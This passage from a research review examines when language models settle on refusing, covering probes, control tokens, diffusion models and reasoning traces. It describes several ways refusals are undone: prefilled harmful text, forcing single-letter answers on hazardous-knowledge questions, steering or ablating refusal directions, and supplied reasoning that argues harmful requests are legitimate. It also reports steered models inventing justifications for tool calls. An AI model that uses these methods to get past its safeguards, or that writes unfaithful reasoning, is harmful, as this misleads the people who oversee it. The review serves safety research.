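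### What later tests found

These results come from Llama 2 and early Gemma models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) used related measures and again found that divergence declined with position. It also found that most of the tokens the base model still preferred more than the trained model did were formatting and punctuation, not harmful words. A divergence score therefore includes changes in style as well as safety.

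Some newer training methods produce a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation in writing before it decides whether to help. The divergence due to safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety. Their divergence stays high throughout the output on safety prompts but low on general prompts. Safety training therefore doesn't always produce shallow alignment. But sustained divergence doesn't prove that refusal is robust, because a model that had merely learned a new way of writing would also diverge at every token.

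Lyu and colleagues tested whether Qi and colleagues' recovery training also works when an answer turns harmful later. They used answers with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text, either at the start or partway through a refusal. After recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 4% to 21% of cases when the harmful text came at the start, and in 18% to 34% when it came partway through a refusal. With ordinary refusal training, the rate for harmful text partway through a refusal was 77% to 86%. It fell to 3% to 6% when Lyu and colleagues also trained the model on answers that turn harmful late.

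The second test counts against strong versions of both views. The model often went on to comply even though the request was unchanged and the answer had opened with a refusal. More recent text outweighed both the prompt and the opening words. Because the researchers supplied that text, the test shows that a refusal can be overturned, but it does not show that models often abandon refusals on their own.

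### The case for prompt processing

The best evidence that refusal is settled by the end of the prompt is that probes can predict it almost perfectly before the answer starts. The layers that Li and Harris restored also contributed far more to safety while the model processed the prompt than while it answered.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, traced the effect more precisely to the control tokens. They studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, using harmful and harmless requests matched for length. On harmful requests, many attention heads at the last control token shifted their attention from the request to the control tokens. The researchers then patched activations from harmless runs into harmful ones. Patching the control tokens made the models much more likely to begin complying than patching the request did.

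The control tokens seem to collect a summary of the request, and the first word depends more on that summary than on the request directly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refused far less when the control tokens were missing. Some of the control tokens' stronger effect may come from being closer to the output. The patching experiment measured only the start of compliance, so it cannot show how much the summary affects the rest of the answer.

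A forum post about Gemma 3 27B makes the stronger claim that prompt processing largely determines the whole course of an answer. It describes a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 16 that was active while the model processed the prompt but exactly zero at every generated token measured, in both refusals and creative answers. A score at layer 40 still distinguished the two kinds of answer, and ablating the feature only during prompt processing changed what the model then wrote.

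This hypothesis has little support so far. The post gives no figure for how many refusals changed, and a refused request for weapon instructions differs from a creative task in many ways besides being refused. Even if one feature is inactive during the answer, others could still play a role.

Attention makes the vectors computed for the prompt available at every later token. If they influence the hundredth word, that doesn't show whether the decision to refuse was fixed at the start or is recomputed from the prompt at each token. In Sarvam-30B, refusal may depend on a signal renewed at every token.

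### When the answer is a single letter

If a model must answer with one letter, no later words can change the outcome. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used this format to test Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked both models the same questions in open form, without the lettered options.

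Llama refused about 10% of the time on the open questions, and Qwen about 1%. Both almost never refused when the questions had lettered options. In that format, they answered questions they usually refused in open form, and were correct about as often as on the other questions.

The drop in refusals came mainly from the instruction to reply only with a letter, not from the options themselves. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the researchers varied the instructions and measured the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals. Telling the model to reply only with a letter cut that probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling it only that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

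Part of the drop occurs simply because an instruction to write only a letter makes every other word less likely. But the refusal signal inside the model also weakened. At layer 11 of Llama, activations on usually refused questions had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open-ended and less than 0.04 when they had lettered options. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The researchers measured this at a control token, before the model had written any of its answer.

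Epifantsev and colleagues propose that a fast process for choosing an answer letter pre-empts a slower build-up of refusal. They tracked both with a tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. The correct letter became likely at layers 15 to 18, while on open questions the refusal word's probability rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25. Ablating the ten attention heads that most promoted the letters raised the probability of the refusal word from under 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads had little effect.

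That is some evidence of competition, but the recovery was small, and it did not occur in Qwen. Something else also seems to be involved, because the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, before the letter emerged, and the ablated heads were in layers 24 to 31. The format instruction may weaken refusal while the model is still processing the prompt. If so, the outcome here is settled by the end of the prompt, but it depends on the requested form of the answer as well as the hazard in the question.

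### When the model refuses mid-answer

In one case, the prompt did not settle whether Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse. Given a disguised request for weapon instructions, the model named the weapon, wrote a sentence that began to comply, and then started the next sentence with "However" and refused. Anthropic's researchers describe the case in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability publication.

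The attribution graphs suggest that the refusal came late because the model had not detected the danger by the end of the prompt. It had assembled the weapon's name from separate pieces without representing the whole word in advance. Even after writing the name, it did not connect the weapon with the request for instructions until it restated the task in its answer.

The model still did not stop at once, and at that point it had only about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. A little later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving specifics, but after the next word, the sentence's grammar kept the model going until a punctuation mark. At the sentence break, features for harmful requests and features for new sentences together made "However" more likely.

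The researchers tested this by switching off the new-sentence features. When they held attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused without "However". When they let attention change, the model kept complying. So the sentence break seems to matter, partly through changes in attention.

Neither view predicts the outcome well. The model refused because it detected harm in its own answer, after neither the prompt nor the opening words had triggered a refusal. The first-words view still helps explain why the refusal came late, because the pressure to finish a sentence delayed it.

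The same pressure can keep a refusal going. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe how an unusual spelling led Haiku to refuse a harmless question about detecting bombs, saying that it did not give advice about creating them. The graph suggests that once the reply began "I do not provide", the next words had to name something Haiku would refuse, so it substituted a harmful request for the real one. When the researchers suppressed its refusal features, Haiku completed the sentence with "bomb detection", which described the question correctly but is not something it normally refuses.

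### When the answer does not run from left to right

Ordinary language models write the first words of an answer first, so it is hard to tell whether refusal depends on when a word is written or where it appears in the answer. Diffusion language models separate the two. They start with an answer that is all blanks, predict every position at once, and keep some of the predicted words at each step, so they may write the middle of a sentence before its beginning.

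Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When the chat versions refused, the words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of steps, and near the start of the answer. To separate the effects, the researchers fixed a refusing or complying phrase before the first step and varied its place in a 128-token answer. The percentages are rates of harmful answers:

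| Model and inserted phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusing | 86% | 8% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base, refusing | 66% | 11% | 36% | 60% |
| LLaDA chat, complying | 1% | 94% | 51% | 30% |
| Dream chat, complying | 2% | 74% | 20% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that words fixed early affect safety wherever they appear. This is clearly true of LLaDA, where a phrase near the end still had a large effect, but in Dream a phrase placed there lost most of its effect. A phrase's position therefore matters even when the time at which it is fixed stays the same, perhaps because an opening phrase determines what kind of text can follow.

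The models' refusal signals often appeared and then disappeared. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the top prediction for some early position at some step, but the model fixed such a word in place in only 4% of them, compared with 98% of safe answers. The signal lasted about 21 steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones.

The researchers then changed only the rule for choosing which words to make final, so that a persistent refusal word would be kept. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 29% to 23% in LLaDA and from 10% to 5% in Dream. The models' weights did not change, so the sampling procedure alone can determine whether a request is refused. On another benchmark, however, LLaDA's already low rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 1.6%.

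Other work on these models supports the same conclusion. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, compared diffusion with left-to-right sampling and concluded that the sampling method affects safety independently of the model's learned representations. *DiffuGuard* reports that the safety of tokens fixed early has a decisive influence on the final output. *A2D*, a counterpart to recovery training, teaches the model to signal the end of the text wherever harmful content appears, regardless of the order in which it writes. This training cut the success rate of an attack designed for diffusion models from over 80% to 1.3% in LLaDA and to zero in Dream.

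The prompt still matters in these models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* steers refusal with a direction extracted from a single pass over prompts alone, which shows that the prompt contains a usable signal. It doesn't show that the prompt settles the outcome, because the steering continues while the model writes the answer.

### Why "shallow" does not mean "early in the layers"

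"Shallow" in "shallow safety alignment" refers to positions in the text, not to layers of the model. The model uses the same weights at every position, so training that mainly affects the first few words of the answer need not have changed the early layers.

A model might settle on "I cannot" only in its last few layers, and the rest of the refusal might then follow mostly from those words. Or an early layer could detect harm again at every word and keep the refusal going throughout a long answer. The KL divergence compares only the models' outputs, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

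The usual measurements cause confusion, as does the shared word "shallow". Researchers often record activations at the last control token and score the first word the model writes, so a study that compares layers may examine only one position in the text. In reasoning models, that position is not the start of the answer. Both claims also suggest that refusal should be easy to disable, so readers may take a successful attack as evidence for either.

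*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* avoids this by tracing causes across both layers and tokens. In Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, it finds a sparse pattern of activity that contributes to refusal and often survives when an attack suppresses the refusal signal at the final position. Measuring only that position would make it seem that the model had never started to refuse.

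## Has a reasoning model settled on refusal before it starts to reason?

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, so in principle they can weigh a request in words and change course. But researchers can often predict from a model's internal state at the start of the trace whether it will refuse. The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026). They found that most outcomes are predictable at the start of the trace and stable soon afterwards, and they conclude that reasoning models deliberate about safety much less than people assume. These results don't prove that the model decided in advance, because a deliberation that nearly always ends the same way is also predictable.

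### Predicting refusal from the first reasoning token

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them adversarial requests that disguise their purpose. They chose these harder prompts over most standard safety benchmarks because the more safety-trained models refuse nearly everything in those benchmarks. Their 2,885 harmless prompts came from tests of over-refusal, so many of them sound dangerous. For the probes, they enlarged this harmless set to 6,750. Four classifier models labelled each final answer without access to the reasoning trace, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three labelled it as one.

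The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the final-layer activation at the first token of the trace. Its AUROC on pooled harmful and harmless prompts was 0.971 for Qwen3-8B, 0.949 for Olmo, 0.939 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.897 for Phi-4.

Pooling harmful and harmless prompts could inflate these scores. If a model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, a probe that detected only harm would predict every outcome, whether or not the model had decided anything. Among harmful prompts alone, a probe can't succeed by telling the two sets apart. Ri and colleagues emphasise an AUROC range of 0.84 to 0.95, which leaves out Qwen3-8B's pooled score and so appears to describe the two sets separately. The matching range is 0.76 to 0.88 for balanced accuracy, which averages the probe's accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers. The probes therefore still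 seem to predict refusal when the sets aren't pooled.

The models' refusal rates also suggest that pooling contributed little. GPT-OSS-20B refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts and 44.9% of the main set of harmless ones. Harmful prompts therefore account for about 59% of its refusals and 29% of its compliant answers. A probe that knew only which set a prompt came from would have an AUROC of about

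0.5 + (0.59 − 0.29)/2 = 0.65

In the other three models it would do worse, because their refusal rates on the two sets were closer together.

The signal appears late in prompt processing, but before the first word of reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the prompt. In all four models, the probes were weak over most of the request and improved sharply near its end. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since what the user wants often isn't clear from half a request.

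### What the probe may be reading

As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a second probe that was given only the first word of the trace. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 in three models and 0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B, so the first probe was using something other than the word. In Olmo, the control scored exactly 0.500 with no spread, as it would if every trace began with the same word, like the "okay" in *First Token Matters*.

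The control doesn't rule out that the probe is picking up what the model is about to write, since a final-layer activation has to carry the information needed to predict the next token. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, demonstrated this on reasoning puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong candidate, using cases where it later answered correctly. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time. Another probe, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

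When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with its reasoning mode on, the order reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, task and type of probe together, so they can't say why. For refusal, the risk is that the first-token probe detects the sentence the model is about to write at the start of its trace, rather than the final outcome. If that sentence helps to determine the outcome, the probe's predictions would still be correct, but they would not show that the model had settled the outcome before writing the sentence.

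The probe may instead detect how harmful the request seems to the model. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a medical model's internal states into words as it reads a request and as it answers. Safety concerns appeared during reading for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests that the model went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared during reading for only five of the 14, but for all 14 once the model began to answer. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but the model complied. The numbers are small, but they suggest that concern can be present early without a decision to refuse. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on outcomes, so it can't rely only on a concern that refused and answered prompts share equally, but it could still rely on how strong the concern is.

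The signal also fades as reasoning proceeds. Ri and colleagues measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers lie at each position t in the trace:

J(t) = squared distance between the two groups' average activations ÷ variation within the groups

J was high at the first token, fell through the body of the trace and rose again at the end. Five more reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. The fall may occur only because traces discuss different things at the same relative position, which increases the variation within each group. Still, the fall makes it harder to argue that the model holds a fixed decision in the same form throughout its reasoning.

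### How stable is the outcome once reasoning has begun?

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. From each cut-off trace they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 makes the maximum equal 1, which occurs when refusal is as likely as not (q = 0.5). When 95% of the answers are refusals, the scaled variance is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. With only eight answers per trace, the measured value would average 0.875 even at q = 0.5, because small samples tend to look slightly more uniform than the distribution they come from.

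The average was below 0.2 in every model after the first 20% of the trace, and it fell further as the traces grew. Ri and colleagues conclude that a model mostly completes the course set by the opening of its trace. But an average this low could mean that every trace leans 95% towards one outcome, or that four in five are completely settled and the fifth is still equally likely to end either way.

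Low variance also doesn't show that the outcome stayed the same. Suppose a model refuses in all eight answers after 20% of a trace and complies in all eight after the full trace. The continuation variance is zero at both points, although the rest of the reasoning reversed the result. In a related experiment, the model had to answer as soon as its trace was cut off. If Ri and colleagues did the same, the variance at 20% measures how consistently the model answers when interrupted, without the remaining 80% of its reasoning.

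That related experiment gives some evidence that refusal can change later. As Ri and colleagues let the models write more of their traces, three tended to comply more, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Some of that shift may come from the first fifth of the trace. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

### What changes when reasoning is switched on

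To measure the effect of reasoning as a whole, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome either way, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

Where labels did change, no model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. The researchers also used a more lenient count, which credited any shift in the desired direction even if the majority stayed the same. The results were similar, with a mild exception for Phi-4.

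This is good evidence that reasoning did not make these models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence that reasoning had no influence, because in the most affected case the usual outcome changed for 30% of prompts, even if for the worse. However, switching reasoning off also changes the text before the answer, so the format may have caused some of the label changes.

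### Most changes of mind have no effect

Reasoning traces sometimes read like real deliberation, in which a concern appears, is dropped and then returns. Ri and colleagues tested whether such passages matter. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three large models label every sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. The three labels matched for 64% of the sentences. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one change of direction, which the researchers call an oscillation.

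For each oscillation, they cut the trace once after the last sentence with the old stance and once after the last sentence with the new one, then sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the answers from the first cut agreed. About 74% of oscillations occurred while the outcome was locked. Depending on the model, between 71% and 92% of oscillations produced no statistically significant change in how often the model refused. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 oscillations per trace, of which 0.10 had a detectable effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.32 per trace, but nearly as many, 0.09, had a detectable effect.

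When an oscillation had a significant effect, it moved the answers toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time. So a change of stance in the trace can shift these models' answers to match, although it rarely does.

The locked oscillations show that a trace is a poor guide to how undecided the model is. They don't show when the model decided, because an outcome that is locked halfway through a trace might have been locked since before the first word or only since the previous sentence. The analysis also counts only visible reversals, so it would miss a model that moved steadily from uncertainty to refusal over several paragraphs.

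### Safety interventions mostly produce more refusals

If reasoning models deliberate too little, prompting or training them to think about safety might help. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert text while the model reasons and six that train it. SafePath, for example, starts the trace with a short sentence about considering safety first. RAPO trains the model, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, to analyse risk at a length that matches how dangerous the request is. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts that the model answered and the second is the share of harmless prompts that it refused, so lower is better for both.

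| Model | No intervention | SafePath | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

None of the nine methods improved both figures in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly trade one kind of error for the other. That conclusion may be too harsh for Qwen3-8B and Olmo. Qwen3-8B refused harmful prompts 7 percentage points more often than harmless ones before RAPO, and 30 points more often afterwards. In Olmo, the gap grew from 8 points to 32. Part of that growth would follow from any general increase in refusal, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't have a large gap. After RAPO, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless prompts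 more often than harmful ones.

The inserted text also made the traces look less deliberative. It reduced the number of oscillations in nearly every case, including the few that affected the answer, and by as much as 95% in Phi-4. A model that has just written a safety warning seems to continue in a similar way, as it would if the trace mostly followed from its opening.

After models were trained on their own traces, the first-token probe worked as well as before and oscillations became rarer. After they were trained on traces from other models, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 and the number of effective oscillations stayed about the same. Early predictability therefore depends partly on training. A less predictable model doesn't necessarily deliberate more, since its answers may just have become more random.

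*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a reinforcement learning recipe that Ri and colleagues did not test. The recipe starts with imperfect, exploratory traces, and the paper reports that it better balances safety and over-refusal.

### The same pattern when models choose tools

Like refusal, calling an external tool such as a weather service is a yes-or-no decision that a reasoning model makes after writing a trace. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. A probe on activations from just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

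As with refusal, predictability dipped early in the trace and recovered by the end. The probe's prediction before reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. A sizeable minority of choices could still have changed during reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues went further than Ri and colleagues by intervening on the signal. They used a difference-in-means direction to steer the models towards or away from tool calls. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of choices in their summary of the results. With the strongest steering and reasoning switched on, the flip rates were:

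| Model and benchmark | Tool call → no tool call | No tool call → tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

When steering produced a tool call, the model often wrote a justification for it. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it mentioned the same problem, then treated the volume tool as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100. Two judge models compared the traces with and without steering. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they gave the same classification to 58 of the induced tool calls. In 53 of those,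 the model made up facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it.

Steering away from a tool call more often led to hedging or visible wavering, but even then some choices did not change. In one case the trace became more than three times as long and included doubts about whether the tool accepted the name of a state. The model then made the same call as it had without steering.

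The experiment shows that a model can write a persuasive trace for a choice that came from outside it. It doesn't isolate a decision made before reasoning, because the researchers steered the model both while it processed the prompt and at every token it wrote, including the trace. Reasoning also seemed to amplify the effect of steering. At the same strength, steering flipped 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning off and 26% to 62% with it on. If the choice had been fixed before reasoning began, reasoning should have added little to the effect. Steering only up to the first reasoning token would be a cleaner test.

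### Does a predictable outcome mean a prior decision?

A probe can predict a refusal before the model has decided to refuse. If every request for help with a particular crime leads the model to the same considerations and the same refusal, the probe only needs to recognise the type of request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a model may decide during its reasoning and still reach the same outcome in every trace.

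A model is more likely to settle on an answer early when the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how early a model's answer can be read from its internal state with how early it becomes clear in the written trace. Scores are higher when the internal state is further ahead of the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 0.012 on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On the harder questions, the answer became readable inside the model at about the same pace as in the text.

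The difficult prompts that Ri and colleagues chose don't resolve this objection. They are difficult in that models often respond to them wrongly, but a model can respond wrongly even when the choice between answering and refusing isn't close. Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the harmful prompts, and for many of those the choice may not have been close.

Even when a probe has a high AUROC, the trace could also affect whether the model refuses. Suppose that a model refuses half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that recovers those probabilities exactly has an AUROC of 0.9, yet one outcome in ten is the less likely one. The probe can't predict these exceptions, because the model's state before it writes anything is the same each time it receives the same prompt. The exceptions must come from the words that the model happens to sample. Ri and colleagues trained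 their probe on one answer per prompt, so their scores mix how strongly the model leans toward refusing or complying on each prompt with how often it does the opposite.

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured those departures directly. They gave four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. In all four models, answers that shared a trace varied less than answers that shared only the prompt. For some prompts, certain traces always led to refusal and others always led to compliance, so the model can't have settled on the outcome before it began to reason. Many other prompts led to refusal every time, particularly in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and for those the experiment can't show when the decision formed.

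An early refusal signal can also wrongly predict a refusal. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) reports that many poorly aligned reasoning models identify harmful prompts and keep a high refusal score while they reason, but the score drops sharply at the last tokens before the answer.

Even if outcomes rarely change after the first fifth of a trace, the model may deliberate within that fifth. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so its first fifth may be several paragraphs long, enough to identify a danger and weigh an innocent explanation. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* reports that a brief safety reminder, needed only in the first few steps, can redirect a model that has started to reason harmfully, so the outcome must still be open to change at that point.

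Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at when the outcome becomes fixed. They took 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut each trace after every sentence, and had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning ten times per cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, it became fixed gradually, and the model reached its commitment point well into the trace, even though Ri and colleagues could predict most of the same model's refusals from the first token. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their prompts because the outcomes varied, so the results are weak evidence about typical requests.

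## Can reasoning overturn a refusal, or produce one?

In the open models that researchers have tested, supplying reasoning in the trace has turned refusals into answers and answers into refusals, even on requests where the model's usual response was almost certain. But a single word or a slight change of phrasing can also have a large effect, so a refusal may depend on the text of the trace without depending on the reasons in it.

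### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

The case for deliberation is strongest for models trained to deliberate. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI argued that earlier models answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones partly because they had to respond at once and partly because they had to infer the rules from labelled examples.

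The training began with a reasoning model that had seen no safety data. OpenAI gave it prompts together with the rules for each type of request, and the model generated traces and answers that referred to those rules, none of them written by people. A reward model, which was also given the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the filtered examples, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored its answers.

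In December 2024, OpenAI compared o1, which it had trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. o1 was better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. In one published trace, o1 decoded a scrambled request, worked out that the user wanted to avoid the police, considered the relevant rule and refused. Because the request was scrambled, a trigger that reacts to alarming words could not have detected any until o1 decoded it.

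These results don't show how much the reasoning contributed. o1 differed from the other models in general ability as well as in safety training. The training could also have changed o1's default response to a request, in which case it might refuse correctly regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI also trained with deliberative alignment, did not improve on both harmful and harmless requests when Ri and colleagues switched its reasoning on.

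Other developers have used a version of the method in which a small model learns from a larger one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger reasoning model sees the rules and writes traces and answers, which a weaker model learns to imitate. Larger teachers behaved more safely on the training prompts. But the paper attributes some of the student's unsafe behaviour to its base model, which suggests that a student can learn to write safety reasoning and still keep some of the tendencies it had before this training.

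### Supplying the reasoning

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the reasoning trace affects refusal by writing the opening of GPT-OSS-20B's trace and letting the model continue. For seven harmless requests, Reblitz-Richardson argued in the opening that answering would help someone do harm, and the model refused all seven. For ten harmful requests that the model consistently refused, the openings contained increasingly forceful arguments that the request was legitimate. Given the most forceful version, the model complied with six of the ten, and with five in a repeat test.

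The samples are very small. Seven out of seven is compatible with a true rate of 65% to 100%, and six out of ten with 31% to 83%. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the model had irrevocably settled on refusing before it began to reason. Its usual responses were highly consistent, with only 5.6% of the harmful requests in the middle range, where it sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Yet supplied text could reverse some of the refusals that the model normally gave every time.

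It is less clear that the model was responding to reasons. Each argument in Reblitz-Richardson's sample texts ends by concluding either that the safe action is to decline or that the helpful thing is to answer. The model may have followed this conclusion and ignored the argument for it. Giving the model the reasons without the conclusion, and the conclusion without the reasons, would distinguish these possibilities.

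The evidence for reversal comes entirely from the model's answers. Its activations did move along the refusal direction towards compliance as the argument for complying became more forceful. But about one random direction in five showed at least as much movement, so Reblitz-Richardson does not treat this as evidence that the argument acted through the refusal direction.

### Does the trace fit the prompt?

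The model still refused four of the ten harmful requests after reading the most forceful argument, possibly because a model can detect when its trace does not match the request. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* combined supplied traces with steering in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model in the same family, and identified three separate directions. One represents how harmful the request seems before the model reasons, one represents refusal, and the third, which the paper calls the mismatch direction, represents whether the trace fits the prompt.

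Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged its other abilities. The refusal direction was the easiest of the three to read from activations but a poor way to control the model, because steering along it led to endless deliberation. Steering along the mismatch direction changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning trace. Steering one way made the model comply abruptly, and steering the other way produced self-doubt and looping reasoning.

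The researchers conclude that refusal in this model comes from an early representation of harm interacting with written reasoning, and that the mismatch signal controls whether the reasoning overrides that representation. This would explain why the same kind of supplied argument works on some requests and not others. The loops are weaker evidence for this than the smooth changes, because a model may also repeat itself when steering pushes its activations outside their normal range.

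The refusal direction may be easy to read but hard to steer with because it reflects an outcome that other parts of the model have already produced. If so, changing the direction would leave the causes of that outcome in place, and the model might keep reasoning without reaching an answer.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the trace

A different kind of experiment changes the model's internal state and tests whether the existing trace protects the refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They steered the model away from refusing under three conditions:

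| Treatment of the trace | Refusals reversed by steering |
|---|---|
| Kept as the model first wrote it | 39% |
| Removed entirely | 70% |
| Written again under steering | 94% |

The original trace seems to have sustained many refusals. Most refusals survived steering when that trace was kept, but most did not when it was removed. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, nearly all its refusals became compliant answers, more than when it had no trace at all. The new trace therefore seems to have supported compliance.

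Some of these differences may have other causes. Removing the trace gives a reasoning model an unfamiliar format, which could weaken refusal by itself. Steering the model while it writes a new trace also affects many more tokens than steering only the answer. The comparison between the first two conditions is therefore easier to interpret than the one between the last two, and is still good evidence that the written trace affects the answer in this model.

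When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B, the model's reasoning trace for a harmful request changed along with its answer. Without the ablation, the model identified the request as a breach of policy in its trace and concluded that it had to refuse. With the direction ablated, it looked for innocent explanations of the same request, noticed a detail that counted against them, and still complied.

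Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value, which is much more than the average loss Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. Ablation has to act throughout a reasoning model's long trace, so any damage has more chances to accumulate. The larger side effects therefore don't by themselves show that refusal is a more complex process in reasoning models.

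### When the wording matters more than the argument

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that two reasoning traces that open with nearly the same thought sometimes lead to different answers, which should be unusual if the model weighed reasons. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a harmful request about identity theft, supplied different first sentences for the trace, and had the model continue 15 times from each. They scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

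Two openings named the same crime and gave no reason to refuse or comply, yet one led to an average score of 0.98 and the other to 0.00. In the higher-scoring one, the model seemed to be puzzling over the topic by itself, while the other described a question that someone had asked it. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because another opening in which the model was working something out scored only 0.18.

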